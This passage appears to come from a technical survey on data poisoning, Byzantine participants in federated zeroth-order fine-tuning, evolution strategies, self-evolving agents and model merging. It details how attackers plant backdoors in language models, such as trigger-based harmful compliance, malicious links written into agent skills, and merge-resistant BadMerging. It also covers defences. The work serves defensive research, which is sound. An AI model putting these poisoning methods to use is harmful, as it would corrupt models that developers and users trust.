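The method would probably not help much against poisoning, because planted examples shift the average update and the method reduces only the random scatter around it.

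## Malicious participants in federated zeroth-order fine-tuning

In BBoxER, a dishonest contributor can change the training examples, but the developer still counts the votes. In federated fine-tuning, each participant does its own calculations, so a dishonest one can make up the result. The participants usually all try the same random change to the model.

1. The server and all participants generate the same random direction u from a shared seed.
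2. Each participant shifts the model both ways along u and calculates how fast the loss on its own data changes. This gives one number, aᵢ.
3. Each participant sends its number to the server, which combines them into a single number, R.
4. The server sends R back, and everyone makes the same update, w ← w − ηRu.

A seed and one number are enough to rebuild an update to every weight in the model. *SeedFlood* (2026) uses this property to fine-tune language models without a central server. For a model with 355 million weights, a participant can send a seed and one number instead of 355 million numbers.

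A participant that may send anything is called Byzantine. Suppose five participants report 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −100, and the last report is false. The plain average is −19.2, so the step goes the wrong way and is about 19 times too long. Dropping the highest and lowest reports leaves an average of 0.97, and a majority vote on the signs gives a positive sign. Per-sample clipping can't replace these rules, because a malicious participant can skip it.

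A participant who always reports −100 damages the model by moving its weights in random directions, since u is random. An attacker can do more targeted harm by multiplying the true slope by −10. If the four honest participants all report a slope of g, the average becomes −1.2g, and training steadily makes the model worse.

### CYBER-0

*Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger, Bakshi and Bitar, 2025) introduced CYBER-0, which replaces the plain average with a robust rule. Its language-model experiments used the trimmed mean, in which a server that expects up to b malicious participants drops the b highest and b lowest reports and averages the rest.

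The result always lies within the range of the honest reports. A malicious report survives only if b reports above it and b below it were dropped. At most b − 1 of the other participants are malicious, so each of those groups includes an honest report. In the five-report example, a false report of −100 therefore gives the same result as one of 0.9, which is 0.97.

The protection is weaker when honest participants disagree. Suppose their reports are 4.0, 1.0, −0.5 and −1.5, which average 0.75, and the attacker again reports −100. The trimmed mean discards the unusual but honest 4.0 along with the −100 and gives −0.33, so the attacker has reversed the step. The majority of signs is also negative.

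The server can use several directions per step, in which case each participant sends a short list of numbers. CYBER-0 trims these numbers without first rebuilding each participant's full update. If the rebuilt updates were trimmed weight by weight, the result might not be a combination of the shared directions, and the server would then have to send back far more than a few numbers.

Egger and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa with 12 participants, three of them malicious, and one direction per step. The tasks were SST-2 (the sentiment of film reviews), SNLI and TREC (sorting questions by topic). The malicious participants knew the honest reports and worked together. They tried four attacks:

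- a small shift, in which they report the honest average plus a multiple of the honest reports' standard deviation;
- a reversal, in which they report the honest average with its sign changed;
- a scaled attack, which adds a negative multiple of the honest average to that average, with the multiple chosen to move the server's result as far as possible;
- an attack designed for the trimmed mean, in which they copy one of the lowest honest reports when the average is positive and one of the highest when it is negative.

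The table gives test accuracy when participants' data differed moderately.

| Task | No attack | Small shift | Reversal | Scaled attack | Trimmed-mean attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.9% | 93.3% | 91.6% | 91.7% | 92.1% |
| SNLI | 84.3% | 80.8% | 76.1% | 78.4% | 80.0% |
| TREC | 94.7% | 93.3% | 87.7% | 91.7% | 92.2% |

The worst attack lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on SST-2, 8.2 on SNLI and 7.0 on TREC. The drops were almost the same when all participants had similar data. These are good results given that a quarter of the participants were malicious, but they are averages of each run's highest accuracy, which hides any later decline. Plain averaging was not tested under attack, so it is hard to say how much of the accuracy is due to trimming.

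Stronger attacks may exist. The scaled attack uses the multiple that distorts each step the most, but it did less damage on SNLI and TREC than the plain reversal, so maximizing the distortion of each step evidently does not maximize the harm over 20,000 steps.

Accuracy drops faster as the malicious share approaches half. With 16 participants, very uneven data and the scaled attack, SST-2 accuracy was 90% with two malicious participants, 89% with four and 78% with six. With six, the server has to drop 12 of the 16 reports. No rule can work with eight, because if half the participants report 1 and the other half report −1, the server can't tell from the reports which half is honest.

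### What the guarantee covers

Egger and colleagues prove that CYBER-0 converges, which here means that the average squared gradient of the honest participants' loss becomes small. They assume that fewer than half the participants are malicious, that gradients change smoothly and have limited noise, and that no participant's gradient is too far from the honest average. The aggregation rule must also satisfy

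(R − honest average)² ≤ κ · (variance of the honest reports)

for some fixed κ, whatever the malicious participants report. (With several directions, R and the reports are lists of numbers.) In the five-report example, the honest average is 1.0 and the variance is 0.005. The trimmed mean is off by 0.033, so κ must be at least 0.22. The plain average is off by 20.2, which would require a κ of about 82,000, and a larger lie would require still more.

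Neither of their two theorems covers the RoBERTa experiments. The more general theorem needs roughly as many directions per step as the model has weights. The other adds a limit on how fast the loss can change, and then needs at least

64 · ln(2(h − 1)TK/Δ)

directions, where h is the number of honest participants, T the number of rounds, K the number of local steps per round and Δ the accepted probability of failure. With nine honest participants, 20,000 rounds, one local step per round and a Δ of 5%, that is about 1,000 directions. The experiments used one.

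The theorems' guarantees also appear too strong when participants' data differ. Suppose a model has one weight and 12 participants, nine with data that favour a weight of 0 and three who send reports that favour a weight of 1. The best weight is 0.25 if everyone is honest, but 0 if the three are lying. The server receives the same reports in both cases, so any weight it chooses will be off by at least 0.125 in one of them.

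*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) states the general limit. No method can guarantee a squared gradient below

δG²/4

where δ is the malicious share and G² measures how much the honest participants' gradients differ. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, also find an unavoidable error of this kind for first-order training. The trimmed mean is about as good as a rule can be in this respect, since *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) notes that its κ is of the order of the malicious share, which matches the known limit.

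In both CYBER-0 theorems, however, the part of the error that doesn't shrink with longer training is multiplied by the learning rate. This would mean that small enough steps and long enough training could remove the error completely, but the 12-participant example shows that this is impossible. The proof of the general theorem seems to divide one term by the learning rate when it should divide both. Correcting this leaves a fixed error, consistent with the example.

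### FeedSign

*FeedSign* (Cai, Chen and Zhu, 2025) goes further and keeps only the sign of each report. Every participant sends one bit, and the server uses a majority vote to decide whether the model moves a fixed distance along u or in the opposite direction. A malicious participant can send the wrong bit, but it still counts as only one vote.

The experiments compared voting with plain averaging when one of five participants was malicious. The language model was OPT with 125 million weights. SQuAD is a reading test scored by how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones. For the image tasks, only the last layer of a large pretrained model was trained. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories.

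| Task | Averaging, no attacker | Averaging, one attacker | Voting, no attacker | Voting, one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 84.2 | 79.0 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
| SQuAD | 46.1 | 35.8 | 47.4 | 42.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | not reported | 83.9 | 91.9 | 91.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | not reported | 10.9 | 45.3 | 40.8 |

Averaging failed badly on CIFAR-100, while voting lost only a few points. On the eleven language tasks, averaging got worse but did not collapse, and voting beat it modestly on ten. The comparison is imperfect because the attacker sent random numbers to the averaging server and reversed signs to the voting server. Random numbers don't push the model in any consistent direction, so their harm depends mainly on their size. An attacker who sent large reversed slopes would probably have done much more damage to averaging.

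Voting has a weakness of its own, which is that honest votes are often wrong. Each participant estimates the slope from a small batch, and the sign can easily differ from the sign on the full data. Cai and colleagues' convergence result requires

(1 − e)(1 − β) > 1/2

where e is the probability that an honest vote is wrong and β is the malicious share. Honest participants therefore have to be right more than 62.5% of the time if a fifth of participants are malicious, and more than 83% of the time if two fifths are.

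If honest votes are right 60% of the time, five honest participants choose the right direction in 68% of steps. If one of them reverses its own estimate, as the attacker in the experiments apparently did, the figure drops to 61%. If the attacker knows the right direction and always votes against it, the figure is 47.5%, worse than chance. Many of these errors would be harmless, because signs are hardest to estimate when the slope is close to zero and the step barely matters. Still, voting can fail well before attackers make up half the participants. In another image experiment, with 25 participants, voting held up against one or two attackers but did worse with three, 12% of the total.

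### Averaging each participant's reports over time

*Adversary-Robust Learning from Fully Asynchronous Directional Derivative Estimates* (Paul, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents FAR-SIGN, a method that reduces the noise in the votes. It gives each participant a fixed set of directions, so the server can keep a running average of that participant's reports along each one. The server then uses the sign of this average, which is more reliable than the sign of a single report. A malicious participant can distort its own averages, but the server still uses only their signs.

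In one experiment, 51 participants, 12 of them malicious, trained a small network on handwritten digits. The table shows the highest accuracy reached. The comparison methods are versions of CYBER-0 that collect reports in 25 groups before combining them.

| Method | No attack | Random noise | Constant false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR-SIGN | 89.6% | 88.6% | 89.0% |
| CYBER-0 with median | 87.6% | 86.8% | 83.8% |
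| CYBER-0 with trimmed mean | 87.5% | 10.4% | 8.3% |

The trimmed mean did no better than guessing under these two attacks. The grouping is a likely cause. Twelve attackers can contaminate up to 12 of the 25 groups, or 48%, though they are only 24% of participants. Trimming 24% from each end would then leave some contaminated groups in the average, whereas the median can tolerate 12 bad groups out of 25. These versions also rebuilt full updates before combining them, which the original CYBER-0 avoids, so the result is limited evidence against CYBER-0 itself. The main lesson is that the amount of trimming should depend on the number of contaminated reports, not the number of attackers.

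FAR-SIGN may be hard to use on language models. In the tested version, the server stores one running average per participant for every weight, or about 4.3 billion numbers for 12 participants and RoBERTa. The theory also assumes that all participants share the same objective, and the experiments split the data among them at random.

### Lying about a number and training on poisoned data

A participant can also run the method correctly on poisoned data and report the true result. The participant may be an attacker or may have unknowingly downloaded a bad dataset. The slopes it reports are measured from an actual loss, so they are less extreme than −100, but they consistently push the model towards fitting the poisoned data.

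Nearly all the experiments on these methods test participants who deliberately send false numbers. As an exception, Egger and colleagues trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits with 40 participants, ten of whom had systematically wrong labels (a 0 became a 9, a 1 became an 8 and so on). CYBER-0 with the trimmed mean reached 87.6% accuracy, compared with 91.0% for ordinary federated training with no attack. The most damaging false numbers reduced CYBER-0's accuracy to 69.9%, so wrong labels did much less harm. Egger and colleagues did not repeat the label test on RoBERTa. Cai and colleagues argue that their experiments already cover wrong labels because these amount to sending an inaccurate number, but random numbers and consistently wrong labels are quite different over thousands of steps.

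None of these studies tests a backdoor attack. An attacker may well be able to plant a backdoor by sending only one number per step, because it can report the slope of the loss on its backdoor examples, and these reports add up over many steps just as honest ones do.

Trimming would probably not stop a patient attacker from planting a trigger, because it only limits reports that stand out. With 12 participants and the three highest and three lowest reports dropped, each of the six remaining reports has a weight of 1/6. If the attacker's report is an ordinary one plus a small planted slope, it is among those six about half the time. The planted slope therefore has an average weight of about 1/12, the same as in a plain average. As with clipping, no clean examples counteract the trigger.

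Voting has a similar weakness. If honest votes are right 60% of the time, four honest participants split two against two in about 35% of steps, and a malicious fifth participant then decides the direction of the step alone.

Defences for first-order training have more information to use, because each participant sends a large update. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, use a neural network to compare participants' updates with one another and with earlier versions of the model, and give less weight to those that are inconsistent. They report accuracy 1.21% higher than with existing defences. A server in zeroth-order fine-tuning receives too little information in any one step for this kind of comparison, but it could store all of a participant's reports, since 20,000 of them take up only about 80 kilobytes.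 Adding up these reports along their random directions would give a noisy estimate of how each participant has been changing the model, although an honest participant with unusual data might look just as suspicious as an attacker.

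## Targeted poisoning and what selection among perturbed models would do with it

An attacker can often plant a behaviour by adding a small number of examples to the fine-tuning data, without taking part in training, at least when the model is trained with first-order methods. Whether ES could withstand attacks of that strength depends largely on the reward.

### How few examples an attacker needs

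Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute ran the largest poisoning tests so far, described in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and generally gave the larger ones proportionally more text. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. It worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

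They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. Attack success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the amount of clean data varied from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same result. The poisoned Llama models still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and their scores on standard tests hardly changed.

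Averaging probably explains this. The Llama models went through the data once in batches of 32, so 100 poisoned examples had a total weight of 100/32, or about 3.1 full batches, however many clean examples there were. Clean examples without the trigger do little to cancel the poisoned examples' effect. The expected update in ES adds up in the same way, but ES also drifts randomly, and this drift grows with the square root of the number of steps. With 100 times as much clean data and one pass through it, the drift would be ten times as large while the effect of the poison would be no larger, so extra clean data might make an attack on ES less reliable. However, ES runs on language models have tended to repeat a few hundred examples over hundreds of steps rather than pass once through a large dataset.

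It is less clear whether larger models are easier to poison. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights on datasets of 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them harmful. The harmful examples taught the models to answer dangerous requests, to show a political bias or, when the prompt gave a certain year, to write insecure code. The researchers scored each behaviour from 0 to 1 and measured how much the score rose over five passes through the data. In their regression, the score of a model ten times as large rose by about 0.15 more on dangerous requests and 0.09 more on bias. For the code backdoor, the difference was about 0.06 and could be due to chance. Against the general trend, larger Gemma-2 models probably learned less from the poison than smaller ones.

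Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) found in *PoisonForge* that model size had no consistent effect on how often poisoning succeeded in 12 models with 2 to 32 billion weights. They added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones and used no trigger phrase. The main attack aimed to make the model mention a chosen year, animal, place or name whenever it wrote a poem. It succeeded 38.8% of the time on average across 16 versions, but for 11 of the 12 models at least one version succeeded more than 70% of the time, and the highest rate was 91.5%. The planted word appeared in fewer than 0.5% of answers to other tasks, and scores on three standard tests changed by an average of one percentage point.

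More poison generally makes an attack more successful. In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that made models recommend a particular brand when a natural-sounding phrase appeared. The table shows the attack success rate for different amounts of poison.

| Model | 10 examples (1%) | 50 (5%) | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 60.7% | 66.1% | 89.0% | 96.3% |
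| Mistral 7B Instruct | 46.3% | 74.1% | 92.8% | 94.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 30.8% | 62.8% | 82.5% | 94.7% |

The number of poisoned examples and their share rise together here, so these results can't separate their effects. Ten poisoned examples were enough to have a substantial effect on all three models.

### Some examples do far more harm than others

Which examples are poisoned can matter as much as how many. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. They swapped the preferred and rejected answers in some of a dataset's 42,537 pairs and added a trigger to the prompts. GPT-4 then rated the harmfulness of the model's answers to triggered prompts from 1 to 5.

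With 0.5% of the pairs (about 212) poisoned, a Llama 2 model averaged 2.26 if the researchers chose the pairs at random and 3.42 if they chose the ones with the most influence on training. With random choice, it took 4% of the pairs to reach 3.43. The researchers found the influential pairs using a copy of the model that they had trained on clean data. Llama's influential pairs hardly overlapped with those of the two other models, so an attacker who doesn't know which model the developer will use may do less well. Attacks without a trigger were also much harder, and took 25% of the data with chosen pairs to match 50% with random ones.

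*Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) reports an even wider range in ordinary fine-tuning. Across three backdoors in an 8-billion-weight Llama model, attack success varied from 3% to 80% depending only on which examples carried the poison. Each test kept the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed. A defence that stops a random set of poisoned examples may therefore fail against a carefully chosen set of the same size.

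### How poison can reach a reward

A poisoned output usually changes the weights directly in first-order fine-tuning, but in ES, corrupted data can influence the model only by changing which perturbed copies score well. The table shows how this could happen.

| What the attacker corrupts | How it can affect ES | Is there a signal before any copy shows the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations (outputs to imitate) | The reward measures how probable the listed output is | Yes |
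| Answer keys | The reward compares each answer with the key | No, if the reward is right-or-wrong |
| Preference labels | The reward comes from a model trained on the labels | Usually, because its scores are graded |
| Prompts | The reward covers only part of what the model writes | No, if the reward is right-or-wrong |

A poisoned demonstration has no effect if the reward doesn't depend on it. For example, if a program checks whether an arithmetic expression reaches its target, the solution listed in the dataset doesn't matter. But an error in the answer key changes the reward.

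*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes the view that training on checkable answers tolerates a lot of noise. It objects that an earlier study flipped up to 40% of rewards at random, whereas a real checker makes the same mistake every time. Averaging over copies and steps can reduce the effect of random flips, but not the effect of a consistent mistake.

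Preference labels usually affect fine-tuning through a reward model, a second network that learns from people's choices to score answers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that poisoned preference labels cannot affect GRPO with a rule-based reward. The same is true of ES with such a reward. If ES uses a poisoned reward model, however, the population doesn't protect against the attack, because the same corrupted model scores all the copies. Developers normally train the reward model by first-order methods, so the attack may succeed before ES starts.

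Even a correct checker with a correct answer key leaves some room for attack, because a checker that reads only the final answer does not evaluate the rest of the text. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor by adding about 200 poisoned prompts, roughly 2% of the data, to GRPO training without altering the checker. After training on mathematics, a Llama 3 model gave harmful answers to 75.7% of triggered prompts, up from 9.0%. It scored about as well in mathematics as a model trained only on clean data.

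### Selection needs something to select

With a right-or-wrong reward, ES can reinforce a planted behaviour only if some copies already show it and score higher as a result. Let p be the probability that a copy with random noise in its weights gives the planted answer to a particular question. The probability that none of N copies gives it is

(1 − p)^N

If p = 0.001 and N = 30, this is about 0.97, so in about 97% of steps the planted question adds zero to every copy's score and has no effect on the update. The clean questions still train the model.

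Cho and Han give a more general formula for paired copies. If a pair gets equal scores with probability q, all N pairs tie with probability q^N. Keeping that probability below δ takes at least

log δ / log q

pairs. For a planted question with p = 0.001, q is about 0.998 if the two copies behave independently. Fifteen pairs then all tie on it 97% of the time, as before, and it would take about 1,500 pairs, or 3,000 copies, to bring this below 5%.

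Cho and Han also estimate q from the model's accuracy, the batch size and the correlation between paired copies. The estimate worked well for ordinary mathematics problems but breaks down for very rare behaviour. For 16 questions with p = 0.001 and no correlation, it gives a probability of 2.2. They recommend measuring q directly when the behaviour is very rare.

About 15 of the 15,000 copies in a 500-step run would show the behaviour, even though the chance of no signal at each step is 97%. The table extends this to other values of p. Its last column applies the earlier cap on the pull of a single example.

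| Probability per copy (p) | Steps in which all 30 copies lack the behaviour | Copies showing it in 500 steps | Largest possible pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 99.97% | 0.15 | 0.00004 |
| 0.001 | 97% | 15 | 0.0034 |
| 0.01 | 74% | 150 | 0.027 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 1,500 | 0.18 |

These figures assume that p stays constant, but p would rise if ES reinforced the behaviour, and the pull would rise with it. At p = 0.1, the pull can be about 50 times as strong as at p = 0.001, so an attack could start very slowly and then speed up.

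Random drift may prevent it from starting. Take the earlier invented case, with two planted examples in a batch of 200 and a standard deviation of 0.03 between the copies' scores, and suppose that each copy gives either both planted answers or neither. At p = 0.001, the planted examples can move the model at most 0.56 times the learning rate along any one direction in 500 steps. Random drift along that direction has a standard deviation of 4.1 times the learning rate, which would hide the planted push. If half the copies gave the planted answers, the push could reach about 66 times the learning rate, far more than the drift.

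Z-scoring weakens this protection late in training. Once the standard deviation of the copies' scores falls to 0.002, the same rare behaviour can produce a push of 8.4 over 500 steps, about twice the drift. So the argument for ES is strongest when the behaviour is very rare and training stops before the clean task is nearly solved.

### Rare for whom?

Some behaviours an attacker might want are more likely than others to appear in perturbed copies of the model. Asked whether a car seat passed its crash tests, some copies might well give the false answer, since there are only two obvious ones. An invented web address with 30 random characters would probably never come up by chance, and neither would other long planted outputs if the reward requires an exact match.

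Planting more questions also raises the chance that some copy gives a planted answer. If an attacker adds 50 questions about the car seat, each with p = 0.001, and the copies' answers are independent, the probability that none of the 30 copies gives any planted answer drops from 97% with one question to 22%. One such answer earns only a small reward, but it might move the model towards a general rule that also earns reward on the other 49 questions.

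The way copies produce answers could make ES more robust than GRPO. GRPO samples its answers at random, so an answer with a probability of 0.001 will eventually appear. Copies in ES usually give their single most likely answer, so the noise in the weights has to make a very unlikely answer the most likely one, which small noise may never do. In that case p for a perturbed copy would be far below 0.001, and ES might miss a behaviour that GRPO would find.

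Guo and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on this too much. Before training, five models already gave harmful answers to the triggered prompts 9% to 25% of the time. If perturbed copies showed the behaviour at the same rates, at least one of the 30 would show it in at least 94% of steps. An attacker doesn't need to teach a model a new behaviour if the reward can bring out a suppressed one.

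A wrong answer that no copy gives can still do some damage, because it uses up a training example. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by GRPO after replacing some answers with strings that the model was unlikely to produce. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 44.5% with a tenth of the answers replaced and 36.1% with half replaced. This loss of general performance doesn't help an attacker who wants to produce one specific behaviour.

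### Graded rewards remove the barrier

Cross-entropy rewards a copy for making the planted answer more probable, even if the copy still gives a different answer. Suppose the noise in one copy raises the probability of the planted answer from 0.001 to 0.0011. The copy's reward on that example, the logarithm of the probability, rises by 0.095, whereas a right-or-wrong reward would stay at zero.

The planted example also influences selection more than most clean ones do. If the same noise raises the probability of a correct answer on a clean example from 0.90 to 0.91, the reward on that example rises by only 0.011, about a ninth of the rise on the planted example.

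Long planted outputs also become learnable, because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its word fragments, so a copy can score higher by making one fragment more likely. Over many steps, ES can build up an answer that none of the original copies would have given. In this respect, ES works much like first-order training on the same demonstrations, but with more noise.

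The same applies to the two-point methods that Gollapudi and colleagues studied, since they use the loss on each example. Per-sample clipping would again cap each example's contribution, but it would not restore the barrier, because a clipped contribution still points towards the planted answer. A graded score from a poisoned reward model could guide ES in a similar way, at least on prompts that contain the trigger.

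Cross-entropy avoids the ties of right-or-wrong rewards by responding to small improvements, but it responds to small improvements in planted behaviour as well.

### Planted rules in self-evolving agents

Self-evolving agents provide some evidence that an improvement loop can preserve planted behaviour. These systems use a language model to carry out tasks, review the results and write the lessons into reusable instructions called skills. The model's weights usually stay fixed, and the agent's behaviour changes because later tasks use the new skills.

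Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor*, studied an attacker who can add tasks to the agent's training but can't edit its skills. In one version of the attack, the attacker tries to make the agent add something unwanted, such as a malicious link, to a normal answer when a trigger appears. In another, the attacker tries to make the answer wrong. Lin and colleagues consider wrong answers harder to plant, because self-evolution reinforces whatever solves tasks.

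In a preliminary test, they tried a simple version of the first attack on two benchmarks with four self-evolution methods each. It succeeded on 28.8% of triggered tasks on average. It never succeeded in three of the eight combinations. In the combination with the highest success rate, 60%, the agent solved 82.4% of triggered tasks and 82.2% of ordinary ones, so the attack could not be detected from its accuracy. Their full method, BadEvolve, which analyzes why an attempt failed before revising the tasks, did substantially better.

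In some failed attempts, the agent concentrated on getting the answers right and left the planted rule out of its skills. In others, it wrote the rule down but later didn't load the skill or didn't follow it. Selection for good results can therefore filter out a useless rule, but not reliably.

The parallel with ES is limited because the agents work with text. A poisoned task can lead the language model to write down a rule, whereas under ES with a right-or-wrong reward, random noise in the weights has to produce the behaviour first. ES wouldn't favour an added link if it earned no extra reward, but it wouldn't remove the link as long as the answers stayed correct, so further ES training might well leave such a behaviour in place in a model that already had it.

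### No direct comparison yet

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment that fine-tunes a language model on targeted poison with ES or another zeroth-order method and compares attack success with first-order training at equal clean accuracy. The tests by Gollapudi and colleagues come closest, but their wrong labels were random.

Equal clean accuracy matters because a method that learns less overall will usually learn less of the poison too. Gollapudi and colleagues' zeroth-order models were less accurate than their first-order ones on the original SNLI labels. If a backdoor also worked less often in the zeroth-order models, weaker learning alone could explain it.

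The choice of poison could distort a comparison just as easily. Given the range of 3% to 80% that Muhamed and colleagues found, a single random set of poisoned examples might make either method look safe. A set chosen for its effect on first-order training might also do less harm to ES, so a fair test would require a separate search for the most damaging examples for each method.

A useful first step would be to measure p before training. If 3,000 perturbed copies of the original model all lack the planted behaviour, p is probably below 0.001. If the argument from selection holds, ES with a right-or-wrong reward should resist poison that teaches such a rare behaviour, but not poison that teaches one that a tenth of the copies already show. With a cross-entropy reward, p should matter much less, and attack success should be closer to that of first-order training.

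## Averaging the weights of separately fine-tuned models

The noisy copies in evolution strategies all answer the same training questions, including any planted ones, whereas separately fine-tuned models can be trained on different data. If several models started from the same base, a developer can average them weight by weight into a single model, which is one form of model merging. Developers usually merge models to improve accuracy or combine skills, but merging can also weaken a backdoor that only some of the models have.

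*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) explains that averaging weights doesn't work for networks trained from scratch, even if they began with the same random weights. Shared pretraining keeps fine-tuned models close enough together that the averaged model is usually at least as accurate as the individual models are on average.

### Why a diluted backdoor can fail suddenly

Let w₀ stand for the weights of the base model and Δᵢ for the change that fine-tuning made in model i. The average of k models is

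w₀ + (1/k) · Σ Δᵢ

Suppose all k models learned the same task, but one also learned a backdoor. Roughly, every Δᵢ contains the same task change, T, and one also contains a backdoor change, B. The average then contains all of T but only B/k.

In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) isolated B by subtracting a clean model's weights from those of a backdoored model trained for the same task. They called the difference a backdoor vector. When they added it to clean image classifiers at increasing strength, attack success rose sharply while ordinary accuracy stayed about the same.

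Attack success isn't proportional to the strength of the backdoor because a classifier has to pick one label. Take a hostile restaurant review that contains the attacker's trigger. Suppose that a model calls a review positive if its score is above zero, that clean models give this review −4, and that the backdoor adds 10. If the score changes in proportion to the weights, the average of one backdoored and k − 1 clean models gives the review

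−4 + 10/k

The backdoored model alone gives a score of 6 and an average of two models gives 1, so the attack works in both cases. With three models, the score is −0.7 and the attack fails. An average of nine models would still classify a lukewarm review as positive if clean models score it at −1. Over many reviews, the attack's success rate can therefore stay high at first and then fall steeply as more models are averaged.

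Noisy copies scored on one dataset don't dilute a backdoor in this way, because the planted example enters every copy's score.

### Merging several poisoned models

Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, were the first to propose merging as a defence against backdoors. They fine-tuned BERT, an early and fairly small language model, to classify the film reviews in SST-2. They trained one clean model and five poisoned ones, each with a different kind of trigger in 20% of its training examples. The triggers were meant to make the model classify a review as negative. The table gives attack success rates.

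| Trigger | Poisoned model alone | Averaged with the clean model | All five poisoned models averaged | All six averaged | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0% | 59.3% | 17.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| An added sentence | 100.0% | 34.7% | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Unusual sentence structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 20.6% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| Substituted synonyms | 97.9% | 66.1% | 37.2% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
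| Words typical of negative reviews | 81.5% | 58.0% | 48.6% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

Averaging five poisoned models defended against backdoors better than averaging one poisoned model with a clean one. Each of the five had a different trigger, so the model carrying any given backdoor made up a fifth of the average, compared with half in a pair. Merging didn't reduce clean accuracy, which was about 93% for the merged models and 92% to 93% for the poisoned ones.

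The merged model called 47.5% of the reviews in the bottom row negative, compared with 41.4% for the clean model, so merging removed most of the errors that the poisoning had added. Rewriting a review to include words typical of negative ones can confuse any model, even without poisoning.

Another experiment shows that a backdoor can fail abruptly. Arora and colleagues merged a poisoned SST-2 model with clean models trained on IMDB, Yelp and Amazon reviews. The ranges cover the different choices of clean models.

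| Clean models added | Share of the backdoor change left | Success with rare words | Success with an added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| One | 1/2 | 78.0–99.5% | 23.9–99.4% |
| Two | 1/3 | 22.3–53.8% | 6.2–30.5% |
| Three | 1/4 | 13.1% | 5.1% |

Averaging the model carrying the rare-word backdoor with one other model sometimes barely lowered the attack's success rate, while averaging it with two others always cut the rate by nearly half or more. But the number of models alone is a poor predictor of the attack's success. With one clean model, the added-sentence attack succeeded 99.4% of the time if that model was fine-tuned on IMDB and 23.9% if it was fine-tuned on Amazon.

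Training time also mattered. When a poisoned model was trained for nine epochs and the clean model it was merged with for three, the merged model kept an attack success rate of 67.3%, much higher than with other combinations. Longer training probably made the backdoor's change to the weights larger. The effect mostly disappeared when all six models were merged.

The method also worked on larger language models. In one test, merging a backdoored model from the instruction-tuning experiments of Wan and colleagues with a clean model lowered attack success from 92% to 18%, close to the clean model's 15%. In another test, the trigger made a model write malicious text. Merging reduced the success rate from 98.5% to 2.0%, but the merged model kept some of the damage that poisoning had done to other abilities. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it scored 55.5%, compared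 with 61.8% for the clean model and 50.0% for the poisoned one. A developer who knew which model was clean would have done better to use it alone, so merging is more useful when nobody knows which models are poisoned.

Averaging only two models often fails to remove backdoors. In *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, Li, Arora and colleagues (2025) averaged pairs of poisoned RoBERTa models with different triggers and found average attack success rates of 32% to 62%. They proposed instead taking each component whole from one model or the other, so that a backdoor that depends on several components loses some of them. An evolutionary search chooses the arrangement, mainly by penalising connected components that come from the same model. On the same pairs, this lowered attack success to between 22% and 40% with similar clean accuracy. The method needs 20 to 50 clean examples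 of each class to choose among the finished models.

### Backdoors built to survive merging

Unlike the attacks in these experiments, BadMerging, a 2024 attack on image classifiers, was designed for models that will be merged. Pawlak and colleagues compared it with an ordinary backdoor by averaging one poisoned model with nine clean ones. All ten were fine-tuned for the same task from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The table gives attack success rates on two image datasets with 100 categories each.

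| Backdoor in one model of ten | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary, strengthened | 12.2% | 29.5% |
| BadMerging | 27.3% | 84.0% |
| BadMerging, strengthened | 97.2% | 99.99% |

The ordinary backdoor disappeared, as expected after dilution to a tenth. BadMerging survived because its trigger exploits a weakness in the base model. The attacker uses the base model's public weights to design a small patch that already pushes it towards the chosen answer. Every model fine-tuned from that base inherits some of this weakness, so adding clean models doesn't dilute it much. Pawlak and colleagues found that such triggers had an effect even when all the merged models were clean.

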